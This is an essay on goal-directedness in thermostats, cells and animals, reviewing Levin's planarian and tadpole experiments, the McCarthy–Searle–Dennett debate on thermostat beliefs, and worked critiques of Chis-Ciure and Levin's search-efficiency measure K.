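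The test can also miss control that exists. Suppose a landlord installs a switch that turns off the furnace whenever somebody opens a window. An experimenter who opened a window as her disturbance would find no control, even though the thermostat keeps the house warm on cold nights. Philosophers have a similar problem when they define a goal-directed system as one that *would* return to a state if something disturbed it. Tugby argues in *The property of goal‐directedness* that it is hard to state such a definition without counterexamples, circularity or triviality, and that attempts to define dispositions run into closely parallel difficulties. An experimenter can address the problem by using several unrelated disturbances. She also has to check that blocking the sensor hasn't damaged anything else, since a drug that stops an animal from sensing an injury might also stop its cells from dividing.

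### Scoring persistence and plasticity

Philosophers have long sought necessary and sufficient conditions for goal-directedness without reaching a consensus. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) postpone that dispute and introduce quantitative measures, with cases in mind ranging from migrating cells to human motivation. McShea's work on the subject builds on that of Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel, who treated persistence and plasticity as the distinguishing features of a goal-directed system. In this tradition, a persistent system gets back on course after a disturbance, and a plastic one reaches the same end from different starting points.

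To score these two properties, an experimenter could, for example, place 20 cells at different points in a dish and count how many crawl to the source of some chemical. If 18 do, she could give them a plasticity score of 0.9. She could then knock each cell off course and measure how much of the deviation it has corrected after five minutes. If the average is 80%, she could give them a persistence score of 0.8.

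Neither number means much without a comparison. In a small dish, cells crawling at random might find the source 12 times out of 20, which would make a score of 0.9 less impressive than it looks. The scores also depend on which end point the experimenter names. If the source is on the warm side of the dish, cells that seek warmth will score well at seeking the chemical until the experimenter moves either the source or the warm area.

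The marble is a problem here too, because it gets the highest score on both properties. Anyone who wants a definition will see this as a fatal flaw, but it matters less to someone who only wants a scale for comparing a bacterium with a white blood cell. High scores alone can't show that a system has a goal in the sense of a stored set point, so an experimenter needs a different intervention to test for one.

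### Changing the goal and leaving the machinery alone

Levin and Resnik's version of plasticity includes openness to a change of goal, which suggests a stronger test. If a system stores its goal somewhere, an experimenter should be able to change the stored goal and let the system pursue the new one. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* places simple homeostatic circuits in the class of systems whose goals can be changed this way. The experimenter has to know how to read and write the set point, but not how the system will reach it.

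An experimenter turns a thermostat's dial from 20 °C to 18 °C and leaves the furnace, sensor and wiring unchanged. The room cools to 18 °C, and when somebody opens a window and doubles the heat loss, the furnace raises its output from 3.6 kW to 7.2 kW to keep it there. The experimenter has to check that the furnace compensates in this way, because many other interventions also change where a system ends up. A smaller furnace might also leave the room at 18 °C on a cold night, but it would have no spare capacity to offset the heat lost through the open window.

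The lamp by the sensor cooled the room to 17 °C, and the thermostat would have returned the room to that temperature after a disturbance, just as if someone had turned down the dial. Nobody could tell the two apart from the room temperature alone. Removing the lamp reveals the difference, because the room then warms up again, whereas a turned dial stays turned after the experimenter has left.

### Worms with two heads

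The best-known attempt to change a system's goal in an animal used planarians, freshwater flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a piece. Planarian cells, like other cells, maintain a voltage across their outer membranes. Neighbouring cells can share electrical current and small molecules through channels called gap junctions, so voltage patterns can spread across a tissue (Levin 2023, *Bioelectric networks*).

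In 2017, Fallon Durant, Levin and their colleagues reported an experiment in which they cut the heads and tails off planarians and soaked the middle pieces for a few days in octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions. They then returned the pieces to plain water. About a quarter grew a head at each end, and nearly all the rest grew into worms that looked normal.

The researchers later cut the worms again, this time in plain water. The two-headed worms produced more two-headed worms. Surprisingly, about a quarter of the pieces from the normal-looking worms also grew two heads. Of 100 treated worms, about 25 would have two heads after the first cut. If the experimenter then cut one piece from each of the other 75, about 19 of those pieces would grow two heads.

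Before the second cut, the normal-looking worms had ordinary tissues, stem cells and activity in the main genes that distinguish head from tail, but their pattern of voltages was different. When the researchers reversed the electrical change, later cuts produced ordinary one-headed worms.

This is much stronger evidence than that from salamanders. The octanol had gone, so it was not distorting what the tissue sensed. The body each worm had also differed from the body it would build after an injury, though the two normally match. This is like turning up a thermostat in summer, which has no effect until the weather gets cold. Levin and Resnik describe planarian tissue as storing a "pattern memory" of what to build after a future injury, and give this as an example of mental representation.

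The one-in-four result doesn't fit the thermostat comparison so well. A thermostat set to 18 °C doesn't produce 18 °C on a quarter of cold nights and 20 °C on the others. The octanol seems to have left the worms without a fixed set point, so that either of two outcomes could follow.

### Tadpoles with displaced faces

In 2012, Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin reported that displaced organs in tadpoles reached roughly normal positions by abnormal paths. They had followed the positions and shapes of the facial structures over the first few months. Both the jaws and the gill arches moved towards normal.

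Powers's comparison shows why the paths matter. Suppose an eye normally moves 2 millimetres forward as the face grows, and in one tadpole it starts 1 millimetre too far back. If each organ followed a fixed programme of movement, this eye would also move 2 millimetres and finish 1 millimetre out of place. If it finishes only a tenth of a millimetre out, something has cancelled 90% of the error. (These distances are invented, but the comparison is the one an experimenter would make.)

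The tadpoles do well on the earlier steps of the test. Their organs end up closer to normal than a fixed programme would predict, and the unusual paths the organs take are the opposing action. The sensor has not been identified, although the researchers suggested that facial structures measure their positions relative to nearby organs. To complete the test, someone would have to find the sensor, block it, and show that the organs then stay out of place. The experiment also did not rewrite a stored goal, since the tadpoles were developing towards a normal frog's face throughout. It is therefore better evidence of correction than the planarian experiment, but weaker evidence of a stored goal.

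### Goals or attractors

A sceptic can accept all these results and explain them without goals. An attractor is a state that a system settles into from many starting points because of how its parts interact, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. A network of chemical or electrical signals can have several attractors. On this reading, a planarian's network has one attractor for a normal body and another for a body with two heads. Octanol moves the network towards the boundary between them, and chance determines which one it settles into after a cut. This accounts for the one-in-four result rather well. Durant and colleagues themselves described the voltage pattern as a switch with more than one stable state. In the tadpole, the tissues might push and pull on each other until the forces balance, which happens when the face is normal.

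Levin doesn't treat this as much of a threat. In his 2022 paper he says that higher-level systems reshape the options of their parts, so the parts can minimise energy and still reach an outcome that serves a goal of the whole. A thermostat with its furnace also has an attractor, at 20 °C, so calling something an attractor doesn't show that it isn't a goal. An experiment could settle the disagreement over whether there is a stored specification that somebody can change separately from the machinery that carries it out.

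Levin and Resnik's usual evidence, a large result from little effort, doesn't settle whether a system stores a goal. They cite a 24-hour treatment that led to a year and a half of leg regrowth in frogs, and they take such results as a sign that the investigator is working with the system at the right level. But pushing over one domino also gets a large result from little effort, and the row of dominoes stores no representation of its final state.

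A more telling experiment, if it could be done, would impose a voltage pattern for a body that the network doesn't already favour, such as one with a single head halfway along the worm's side. If the network has only two valleys, the pattern should fade, and the next cut should produce one of the two familiar bodies. If the pattern sets the tissue's target, the tissue should build the head on the side and rebuild it there after another cut. A run of such successes with different targets would be hard to explain with two fixed valleys. The sceptic could reply that the network has many valleys and that the researcher can choose where to put them. Such a network is possible, since the physicist John Hopfield described one in 1982 that stores patterns as attractors. But Hopfield's network is a model of memory, so a sceptic who gives this reply has conceded most of what Levin wanted.

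Obstacles can also be used to test the two readings. In *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, Levin (2024) compares his mouse on a hill with a bowling ball, whose path anyone can work out from the shape of the ground. A researcher could place a barrier in front of a tadpole's displaced eye, so that the eye could reach its normal place only by first moving further away. If simple forces pull the eye into position, it should come to rest against the barrier. If it goes round, the sceptic would need a more complicated landscape to explain its path. For the test to be fair, the sceptic should have to specify that landscape before the researcher adds the barrier.

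## Whether a thermostat has a goal

An ordinary thermostat has a goal in the engineering sense almost by definition, and it passes the tests of disturbing the room, interfering with the sensor and turning the dial. People who argue about whether it *really* has a goal rarely dispute this. They disagree about whether "goal" means the same thing for a thermostat as for a mouse or a person, and about what else we may conclude from using the word.

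### Three beliefs and one goal

The dispute began when John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", claimed in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that even a thermostat can have beliefs. He considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if the ascription gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

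McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the dial setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise does nothing. He says that with the dial at 20 °C, it believes the room is too cold below 19 °C, too hot above 21 °C, and OK in between. He gives it one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no opinion about the weather, the battle of Waterloo or even whether the heat is on, and he doesn't claim that it understands the concept of "too cold".

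To stop people from ascribing whatever beliefs they like, he sets criteria for a whole system of beliefs at once. A belief predicate B(s, p) is true if the machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s. A good predicate ascribes beliefs that are reasonably consistent and change sensibly as new information comes in. The machine should also act in ways it believes will achieve its goals. If two predicates account for the same behaviour, the better one ascribes fewer beliefs. This excludes stones, because ascribing beliefs to a stone does not help explain anything it does.

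McCarthy admitted that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he included the example partly as a provocation. But he saw some modest benefits in ascribing beliefs to one. Thermostats measure temperature in different ways, but the same three beliefs describe all of them. Ascribing beliefs can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of his own house got too hot, he asked which of two controllers had a false belief. Neither did, and the cause was a stuck valve. He later defended an electric blanket manufacturer's warning that a control left on a cold window sill would "think" the whole room was cold and overheat the bed. McCarthy considered "think" the right word because it helped people put the control in the right place.

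McCarthy counts an ascription as legitimate when it gives the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and the thermostat's belief doesn't seem to meet that test. If we hear that a woman thinks the room is too cold, we expect her to put on a jumper, shut the window or complain, or perhaps to keep quiet if she is a guest. If we hear the same about a thermostat, we expect it only to switch on the heat. McCarthy's policy was to ascribe mental qualities one at a time and to ignore any demand that a machine must also do something else before it can have them. That is reasonable, but it means "belief" tells us much less about the thermostat than about the woman.

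The philosopher John Searle thought that McCarthy had refuted himself. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he argued that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false. Human beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational, and he thought none of these descriptions could apply to a lump of metal on the wall. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reproduces a passage from a later book in which Searle recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. Searle admired the courage of McCarthy's answer, which was that it had three beliefs: the room is too hot, the room is too cold, and the room is just right.

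Searle is right that a theory of mind has to distinguish people from thermostats. McCarthy can do this, since his thermostat has only three beliefs, none of them about its own beliefs, and doesn't reason. But he can't say that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. Searle takes that difference as a starting fact, so his argument won't persuade anyone who doubts it. His argument also applies less to goals than to beliefs, because an engineer who says that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 20 °C hasn't denied that people have goals in some richer sense.

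### Dennett's improved thermostat

Daniel Dennett, also a philosopher, took a position between the two in *True Believers* (1981). He was willing to ascribe a handful of beliefs and desires to a thermostat, but noted that little connects them with temperature in particular. An engineer could attach the same control mechanism to a float and a valve to regulate the water in a tank, or to other parts to regulate the speed of a train. The mechanism would be unchanged, so on this view the only belief it has on its own is that something is too high or too low.

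Dennett then improves the thermostat step by step. He gives it more ways to find out the temperature, including an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that people can tell it they are cold. He adds some geography, so that it can work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. He also gives it more to do, such as buying the cheapest fuel and checking the draught-proofing. Each addition reduces the number of other things its internal states could be about. Nobody could attach the improved device to a water tank and expect it to work, because most of what it stores and does would make no sense there. Eventually only one interpretation is practical, although Dennett thinks that no amount of detail strictly rules out every other interpretation. He also thinks that no particular step turns a device without real representations into one that has them.

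This explains much of the disagreement between McCarthy and Searle. We can describe an ordinary thermostat's behavior as pursuing a goal, but most of the content in "keep the *room* at 20 °C" comes from us and from where the installer put the thermostat. We would have more reason to say that the improved thermostat has a goal about the room, since it could detect people shivering even when its wall sensor read 20 °C.

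### Levin's argument from continuity

*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* proposes that simple homeostatic circuits are the most basic case of goal-directed activity, its "hydrogen atom". Levin answers people who deny that thermostats have goals by arguing that human goals, whatever they are, evolved from something simpler, and that it is implausible that parents with no goals at all once had offspring with real ones.

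On his account, richer goals developed as evolution enlarged the parts of this circuit. A single cell keeps its voltage steady. Cells that share current through gap junctions can keep a pattern of voltages steady across a whole tissue, and the pattern helps guide organ growth. The circuit still measures, compares and acts, but over a larger area and a longer time.

Thermostats aren't among our ancestors, so Levin needs another argument to include machines. He imagines robots that carry cultured human brain cells. Engineers could make a robot with 5% living cells, 95%, or anything in between, and he says nobody has proposed a convincing percentage at which real cognition begins.

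These arguments show at most that there is no sharp line, not that the simplest member of the series has the property. In Levin's own example, the law makes people adults at 18, although development is gradual and nothing special happens on that birthday. He is right, but nobody concludes from this that a newborn is slightly adult.

The heated house, which loses 200 watts per degree, provides a numerical example. Suppose that its heater supplies an extra G watts for every degree the room falls below the set point. If it gets 10 degrees colder outside, the room eventually cools by

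10 × 200 / (200 + G) degrees.

With G at 200, the room cools by 5 degrees. With G at 1,800, it cools by 1 degree, which just meets the tenfold reduction that Powers looked for in his test of control. G can take any value in between, so any minimum for "real" control will be partly a convention. Although control comes in degrees, it can also be completely absent. If somebody cuts the wire from the sensor, G is 0 and the room cools by the full 10 degrees.

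Hydrogen is the simplest atom, but it is as much an atom as helium is. If a homeostatic circuit is like hydrogen, then a thermostat has a goal in the full sense, and a person's goals are only more complicated. Someone who doubts that a thermostat has a goal at all will want a reason to count it as the first element, and the gradual series doesn't provide one.

Levin's best reply is to ask how much goal-directedness a thermostat has, and of what kind, rather than whether it has a goal. He compares agents by the size of the goals they can work towards, in space and time. A microbe may do no more than follow a local gradient. A rat can plan ahead a little, but it can't care about what will happen two months from now in the next town. People can devote their lives to things that will happen after they die. On this scale, a thermostat's goal covers one spot on a wall at the present moment.

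This is a good reply because it is more informative than a yes or no and presses the critic to say which addition to the thermostat would make the difference. But it limits what we can infer from the word "goal". A rat has several goals and will give up some food to avoid a shock, whereas a thermostat has one goal and nothing to trade it against. Much of what we know about rats' goals therefore doesn't apply to thermostats.

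### Granite, particles and a glued dial

Levin's papers are hard to reconcile on where a scale of goal-directedness would begin. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* finds a minimal kind of goal-directedness throughout physics, even in single particles, on the grounds that quantum mechanics leaves their behaviour partly undetermined and that they follow paths of least action. (The action is a quantity calculated over a whole path, and an object takes a path for which small changes would barely alter the action.) Levin suggests that there may be no true zero on the scale of consciousness either. Levin and Resnik, by contrast, require at least persistence and plasticity for goal-directedness, and they exclude granite on that basis.

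The two positions may be closer than they look. The 2022 paper adds that piling particles together doesn't magnify their goal-directedness, and that a rock is probably less conscious than its particles, so perhaps a rock has no goal-directedness of its own. Levin and Resnik's minimum is also mainly a condition for intelligence, which could begin higher up the scale than goals do. But they say that the less advanced forms of pursuing a goal also involve persistence and plasticity. They define plasticity as requiring openness to a change of goal as well as to different starting points, and a particle seems to lack it, because nobody can give an electron a different goal from the one the laws of physics supposedly give it. On the 2026 wording, then, the scale starts somewhere above particles.

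A household thermostat meets most of this wording. It can bring a room to 20 °C from 5 °C or 17 °C. If it controls only a furnace, a room at 25 °C cools only as the house loses heat, and on a 30 °C summer day the thermostat can't reach 20 °C at all. The dial makes the goal easy to change.

Suppose the landlord glues the dial in place at 20 °C. The thermostat regulates the room exactly as before, but nobody can easily change its goal, so on a strict reading it no longer has plasticity and no longer counts as an intelligent system. The same would apply to the thermostat in many car engines, a wax capsule that melts and opens a valve at a temperature fixed in the factory. This seems wrong if the question is whether a system pursues a goal. Being able to change a system's goal is useful evidence that the system stores one, but it is odd to treat this as part of having a goal.

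Levin and Resnik also adopt William James's definition of intelligence as the capacity to achieve a goal by different means. An ordinary thermostat has only one means, running the furnace for longer or shorter periods. A house that could choose between a heat pump, a furnace and closing the blinds would fit the definition better. So the thermostat meets their minimum for intelligence but arguably fails James's definition. They can accept some inconsistency because they treat intelligence as a family-resemblance concept, with a list of typical characteristics and no strict rules. But such a list can't easily settle a much-debated borderline case like the thermostat.

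They concede that some low-level goal-directedness, such as homeostasis, may be best explained by causes and their roles in the system, without mentioning agency or intelligence. A thermostat is a clear example. Calling it an agent does no harm, but the case for doing so is weak by their own practical standard, because heating engineers have managed well enough without the word.

### Borrowed goals

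Another objection is that the goal belongs to the thermostat's owner. She wanted the room at 20 °C and bought a device to keep it there, much as she might have bought a coat to keep warm. *Toward aitiopoietic cognition* (Veloz, 2025) offers a principled way to distinguish a system's own goals from those people give it. Living things are autopoietic: they continually produce the parts and the boundary that keep them in existence, and their goals arise from the need to keep doing so. People set the objectives of machine-learning systems, and those objectives are unconnected to the machine's physical survival.

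Veloz writes about machine learning, but the contrast is even clearer with a thermostat. If the furnace breaks down and the room cools to 5 °C, the thermostat is unharmed. If a mouse's body cooled to 5 °C, the mouse would normally die, and its temperature regulation would stop. The mouse's regulation helps preserve the body that does the regulating, whereas a thermostat doesn't repair its own contacts or grow a new sensor. It would also fail the test Bourrat and Barron propose, since it can't maintain itself or reproduce anywhere.

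One reply is that the thermostat's goal can differ from the owner's. The lamp beside the sensor left the air at 17 °C, which isn't what the owner wanted. But a badly made ruler also fails to do what its owner wants, and we don't conclude that it has its own goal. Unlike the ruler, though, the thermostat resists correction. If the owner lights a fire to warm the room without moving the lamp, the thermostat turns the furnace down.

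A better reply distinguishes between where a goal came from and what pursues it now. The owner's wishes explain why the thermostat is set to 20 °C, but the circuit keeps the room at that temperature and would continue to do so if she died, as long as there was fuel. In a footnote, *Carving teleology at its joints* (Beni and Friston, 2024) mentions a similar argument that the purposiveness of heat-seeking missiles is intrinsic because it doesn't depend on the designer's conscious intentions.

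The missile is a difficult case for the view that all goals come from self-maintenance, because it destroys itself when it succeeds. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies too. A defender of Veloz's view can reply that the sting helps the bee's colony survive, but then the self being maintained is the colony rather than the bee, and no similar reply is available for the missile.

Levin responds by asking whether fish, single cells, or the mitochondria inside cells, which used to be independent organisms, really care about their goals. He takes the lack of agreement as a sign that the distinction is hopeless. But people can disagree about mitochondria and still agree about mice and thermostats. Self-maintenance marks a real difference between those two, which seems to be whether anything is at stake for the system. That matters a great deal for how we ought to treat it, but a thermostat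 can have a goal in the engineering sense with nothing at stake.

### Looking ahead

Beni and Friston accept that very simple things can have goals of a sort, but they call Levin's conception of goal-directedness "monolithic" and want to distinguish different kinds. They do so by how far ahead a system's model of the world reaches. Their proposal uses the free energy principle, a theory on which systems that persist behave as if they were keeping their observations close to what a model predicts. The free energy F of a system with model m is

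F = −log P(o | m) + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o, m)].

The first term measures how surprising an observation o is according to the model. If the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a reading of 20 °C and 0.01 to a reading of 17 °C, the surprise is about 0.7 for the first and 4.6 for the second (using natural logarithms). The second term measures how far the system's estimate Q of the hidden causes s is from the best estimate it could make from the observation. A system can reduce F by revising its estimate or by acting to change what it observes.

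Minimising free energy alone doesn't separate an agent from a cup of tea. Beni and Friston say that a cooling cup can be modelled in the same terms, with equilibrium as its "goal", although it forms no expectations. Unlike a thermostat, the tea does nothing to resist colder surroundings. Agents in the stronger sense also minimise *expected* free energy, which they calculate over the outcomes of actions they haven't yet taken. It equals how undesirable the agent expects an action's outcomes to be, minus the information it expects to gain. On this view, people have goals, unlike the weather. A woman with a hot cup of tea, for example, weighs the risk of scalding her tongue against what she would learn from a small sip, and adds cold milk because she can foresee what it will do.

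An ordinary thermostat only reacts to the present temperature, so it belongs towards the tea's end of this scale. Engineers can move it up by giving it a weather forecast and a model of the house. For example, a house might need 4 kilowatt-hours of heat to warm by one degree and have a furnace that produces at most 6 kW. If the temperature outside suddenly drops from 0 °C to −15 °C, holding the room at 20 °C takes 7 kW (200 watts per degree × 35 degrees), so the room cools even with the furnace at full power. With an ordinary thermostat, it falls to about 18.9 °C after five hours. A controller with the forecast and the model could start the furnace four and a half hours before the cold arrives and warm the room to 22 °C. After the same five hours of cold, the room would be at about 20.5 °C. The controller moves away from its target for a while in order to stay closer to it later, which Levin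 also counts as a sign of intelligence.

An experimenter can test this proposal by giving the controller a false forecast and seeing whether it heats the room for cold weather that never comes. But the proposal ranks systems very differently from self-maintenance. Beni and Friston mention single cells as systems that may lack advanced agency, so the forecasting controller would apparently rank above some cells. For Veloz, every living cell has goals of its own and the controller has none. The two criteria probably measure different properties, and there is no obvious reason why one word should cover both.

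### Aboutness and ancestry

Some critics object to extending *cognition* to simple systems at all. The philosopher Fred Adams, who has written against attributing cognition to bacteria and plants, argues that it requires more than processing information. He holds that a cognitive state must be about something, represent that thing under some aspect, and be capable of misrepresenting it.

A thermostat arguably has the first of these, since the state of its sensor depends on the temperature. It does badly on the second. A child who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O, because she thinks of it as water and not as H₂O. Nothing in a thermostat could distinguish wanting the room at 20 °C from wanting it at 68 °F, or at the temperature its owner prefers.

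An ordinary thermostat doesn't clearly meet the third requirement. When the lamp beside the sensor keeps it at 20 °C in a room at 17 °C, we could say that the thermostat misrepresents the temperature of the room or that it correctly represents the temperature of its sensor, and nothing in the device favours the first description. If Dennett's improved thermostat could see people shivering and compare this with the reading on the wall, it could treat the reading as a mistake. Adams's requirements therefore count strongly against an ordinary thermostat and much less against a complicated one. Even the ordinary one still has a goal in the engineering sense, which doesn't require it to represent anything under an aspect.

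Carrie Figdor, another philosopher, wants researchers to classify cognitive abilities as evolutionary biologists classify other traits. For a biologist, a bat's wing and a human arm are versions of the same trait because both descend from the forelimb of a common ancestor. A bat's wing and a fly's wing are different traits, although both are for flying. By the same standard, two systems that both correct errors don't necessarily share a cognitive ability. This objection is especially damaging to Levin's argument from continuity, which relies on shared descent, because a thermostat shares no ancestors with us.

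Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, try to resolve these disputes by measurement. They suggest that the mark of the cognitive may be how efficiently a living system finds a solution, compared with a random search. This gives them an answer to Figdor, since the flight of bats and flies can be timed and compared without assuming anything about their ancestors. But it means that a thermostat would have to qualify by its score alone, because its evolutionary history would not count. TheSUGGESTION is a weaker answer to Adams. A system could search very efficiently without being able to misrepresent anything, so he could accept all their measurements and still deny that they had measured cognition. The measure is also unlikely to help an ordinary thermostat qualify, since a device that can only turn the heat on or off has very little to search through.

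## Competency as efficiency of search

An ordinary thermostat has only one way to warm a room, so it can't do so if the furnace breaks. The psychologist William James thought that finding another way to the same end was the mark of a mind. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he compared Romeo with iron filings. The filings fly straight to a magnet, but if somebody holds a card in between, they press against the card and stay there, because their path is fixed and it is an accident whether it ends at the magnet. Romeo also goes straight to Juliet when nothing is in his way, but if somebody builds a wall between them, he keeps the same end and changes his path, climbing the wall or finding a way round it.

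James's examples involve movement from place to place. *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* (Fields and Levin, 2022) extends the idea to other kinds of change. Fields and Levin treat competency as skill at navigating a space, which can be any set of states with ways of getting from one to another. A space of body shape might have limb length on one axis and limb width on the other. A salamander's stump is one point in this space, the complete limb is another, and regrowth is a path between them. In a space of gene activity, each gene has its own axis, and a cell moves by turning genes up or down.

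A system sometimes has to move away from its goal in order to reach it. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* gives the example of a dog that has to go around a fence to reach its goal on the other side. Levin suggests that we can estimate a system's intelligence by how well it avoids getting stuck at such obstacles, in whatever space it moves through. To measure this, an experimenter needs to know which moves the space allows and how much effort each one takes.

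### Five parts and a ratio

Chis-Ciure and Levin start from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 theory of human problem-solving. They define a problem space P as five parts, written ⟨S, O, C, E, H⟩. The table applies these parts to a person walking down a 100-step corridor with a wall at the start and a door at the far end.

| Part | Meaning | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| States (S) | The configurations the system can be in, including starting states and goal states | The positions from 0 (the wall) to 100 (the door) |
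| Operators (O) | The moves from one state to another, each with a cost | One step forwards or back, at a cost of 1 |
| Constraints (C) | The moves that are physically impossible in a given state | Stepping back at the wall |
| Evaluation (E) | A score for how good each state is for the system | Distance from the door, where less is better |
| Horizon (H) | How many moves ahead the system looks | 1, if the walker considers only the next step |

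Newell and Simon treated evaluation and constraints as aspects of the search strategy. Chis-Ciure and Levin move them into the definition of the space because living things often change them, for example by relaxing a constraint.

They then define search efficiency:

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

Here τ_blind is the average total cost of reaching a goal state for a walker that chooses randomly among the possible moves, and τ_agent is the average total cost for the system. A system that does no better than chance has a K of 0, and each additional point means a tenfold reduction in its average cost relative to the random walker's.

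In the corridor, the random walker's first step takes one move, because the wall leaves only one direction. From position 1 it is as likely to go back as forwards, so reaching position 2 takes three moves on average. Reaching position 3 from there takes five, and so on up to 199 for the last step. The first 100 odd numbers add up to 100², so the random walker needs 10,000 moves on average. A direct walker needs 100, so K = log₁₀(10,000 / 100) = 2. A walker with only a weak sense of direction, which steps forwards 60% of the time, needs about 488 moves and still has a K of 1.3.

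Now suppose the null model never turns back. It also needs 100 moves, so K = log₁₀(100 / 100) = 0, although the direct walker hasn't changed. Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that K is only as good as its null model, and they require the random walker to face the same constraints and costs as the agent. This rule is easy to apply if the corridor has one-way turnstiles, since they stop both walkers from going back. But if a ratchet in the direct walker's hip stops it from going back, it is unclear whether the ratchet is a constraint, which the random walker must share, or part of how the direct walker searches.

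The same question applies to James's filings. If we count the magnet's pull as a constraint, a filing has no choices and a K of 0. If we count it as the filing's way of searching, the filing easily beats a random walker. K can separate Romeo from the filings only when something is in the way. The card stops the filings from ever reaching the magnet, so their cost is infinite and their K is minus infinity, whereas Romeo's detour lowers his K only a little. Chis-Ciure and Levin mention unforeseen obstacles in their definition of intelligence, but an experimenter has to include one in the test to measure what James had in mind.

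Chis-Ciure and Levin also say that K is automatically normalised for the difficulty of a task, because both costs grow with the size of the space. But in the corridor they grow at different rates. If the corridor is 1,000 steps long, the random walker needs a million moves and the direct walker needs 1,000, so K rises to 3 even though the direct walker is no better at walking.

They show that K values add when the overall cost ratio is the product of the stages' ratios. Searches done one after another don't meet this condition. If two 100-step corridors are joined by a one-way door, a random walker takes 20,000 steps on average to get through both and a direct walker takes 200, so K is still 2, the same as for one corridor. K reaches 4 only if the searches are nested, so that each step along one corridor requires a complete trip down another.

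### An amoeba and ten cell lengths

Chis-Ciure and Levin fill in all five parts for the first of their two biological models, *Dictyostelium*, a soil amoeba that moves towards higher concentrations of a chemical called cyclic AMP. The states are patterns of activity over about 500 patches of the cell's surface. The operators are bursts of protein growth that push out a pseudopod, a temporary foot about 3 micrometres long, roughly every 15 seconds. The constraint is tension in the cell's outer layer, which limits how far a pseudopod can extend. The evaluation is the fuel used per unit of distance. The horizon is one step of 0.3 seconds, because the chemical takes about that long to diffuse across the cell.

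Very little of this enters the calculation of K, which uses only a distance and two times. The cell has to travel ten cell lengths, or 100 micrometres. Experimenters have tracked how quickly these amoebae spread out when they wander at random, and found a rate of 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate the time for a blind search as the distance squared divided by this rate:

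- 100² / 40 = 250 minutes, or 15,000 seconds
- 100² / 30 = 333 minutes, or 20,000 seconds

From earlier experiments, they take the time for a cell that follows the gradient to be about 100 seconds. The amoeba is therefore 150 to 200 times faster than a random search, which gives a K between 2.18 and 2.30. Another common formula halves the random search time and gives a K between 1.88 and 2.00, and they conclude that the order of magnitude is fairly secure.

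The estimate of K is less secure than they suggest. If the amoeba moves 3 micrometres with each pseudopod and extends one every 15 seconds, it takes about 500 seconds instead of 100 to travel 100 micrometres in a straight line, which makes K about 1.5.

The shape of the space matters more. The wandering rate and the directed time come from experiments, but both formulas assume the search takes place along a line. Suppose the cell starts 100 micrometres from the centre of a round dish 2 millimetres across and has to find a spot 20 micrometres wide at the centre. A random walker often wanders off towards the edge, and the standard diffusion equation gives an average search of about 2 million seconds, or 23 days. With the directed time still at 100 seconds, K rises to 4.3. The amoeba behaves as before but appears 100 times more efficient, because the dish gives the random walker more places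 to get lost.

### Worms in barium

The other model concerns the planarian *Dugesia japonica* in a solution of barium chloride, which blocks the channels that let potassium through cell membranes. Chis-Ciure and Levin take their data from a 2019 experiment by Maya Emmons-Bell, Levin and colleagues. About 83% of the worms lost their heads within 72 hours. The worms stayed in barium, but new tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 they had complete heads that tolerated the barium. The change was not genetic. When adapted worms spent 30 days in fresh water they lost the tolerance, and barium destroyed their heads again within a day.

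Gene activity in the tolerant heads differed from that in ordinary heads in about 2,700 (1.98%) of the worm's 138,026 known coding sequences. Levin holds that planarians never encountered barium during their evolution, so the worms seem to have found a few useful changes among a vast number of possible ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate how long a random search would have taken.

1. They suppose that tolerance requires the right change in ten of the 2,700 genes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten.
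2. A worm without its head has about 100,000 neoblasts, the stem cells that build new tissue. Each is supposed to try one new combination every time it divides, so trying them all takes 5.6 × 10²² rounds.
3. At 30 hours per round, this comes to about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, or 190 billion billion years.
4. The worms took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K = log₁₀(6 × 10²⁷ / 3.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 21.

A K of 21 means a sextillionfold advantage, and this is how Chis-Ciure and Levin arrive at a range from about two-hundredfold for the amoeba to sextillionfold for the worm. (They also describe the worm's saving as "roughly ten-billion-fold", which would be a K of only 10.)

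Nearly all of the difference between the two comes from step 1. Nobody measured how many genes have to change together, and the number could be well below ten, since many of the 2,700 differences may be side effects. Other numbers would give very different results.

| Genes that must change | Possible combinations | Time for a blind search | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 million | 46 days | 0.1 |
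| 3 | 3.3 billion | 112 years | 3 |
| 10 | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21 |
| 20 | 1.6 × 10⁵⁰ | 6 × 10⁴² years | 44 |

In every row the worm takes 37 days. If it needs only two genes, it does barely better than chance, and if it needs 20, it is more efficient than chance by a factor with 44 digits. Errors in the measured quantities hardly matter by comparison. Chis-Ciure and Levin give the time between neoblast divisions as 6 hours in one place but use 30 hours in the calculation, and using 6 would lower K by only 0.7.

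They call their estimate very conservative, and it is conservative in two respects. They let the random searcher choose from 2,700 genes instead of all 138,026 sequences, and they let 100,000 cells search at once, which lowers K by 5. But they also assume that only one combination works. If one in a billion combinations works, K falls from 21 to about 12.

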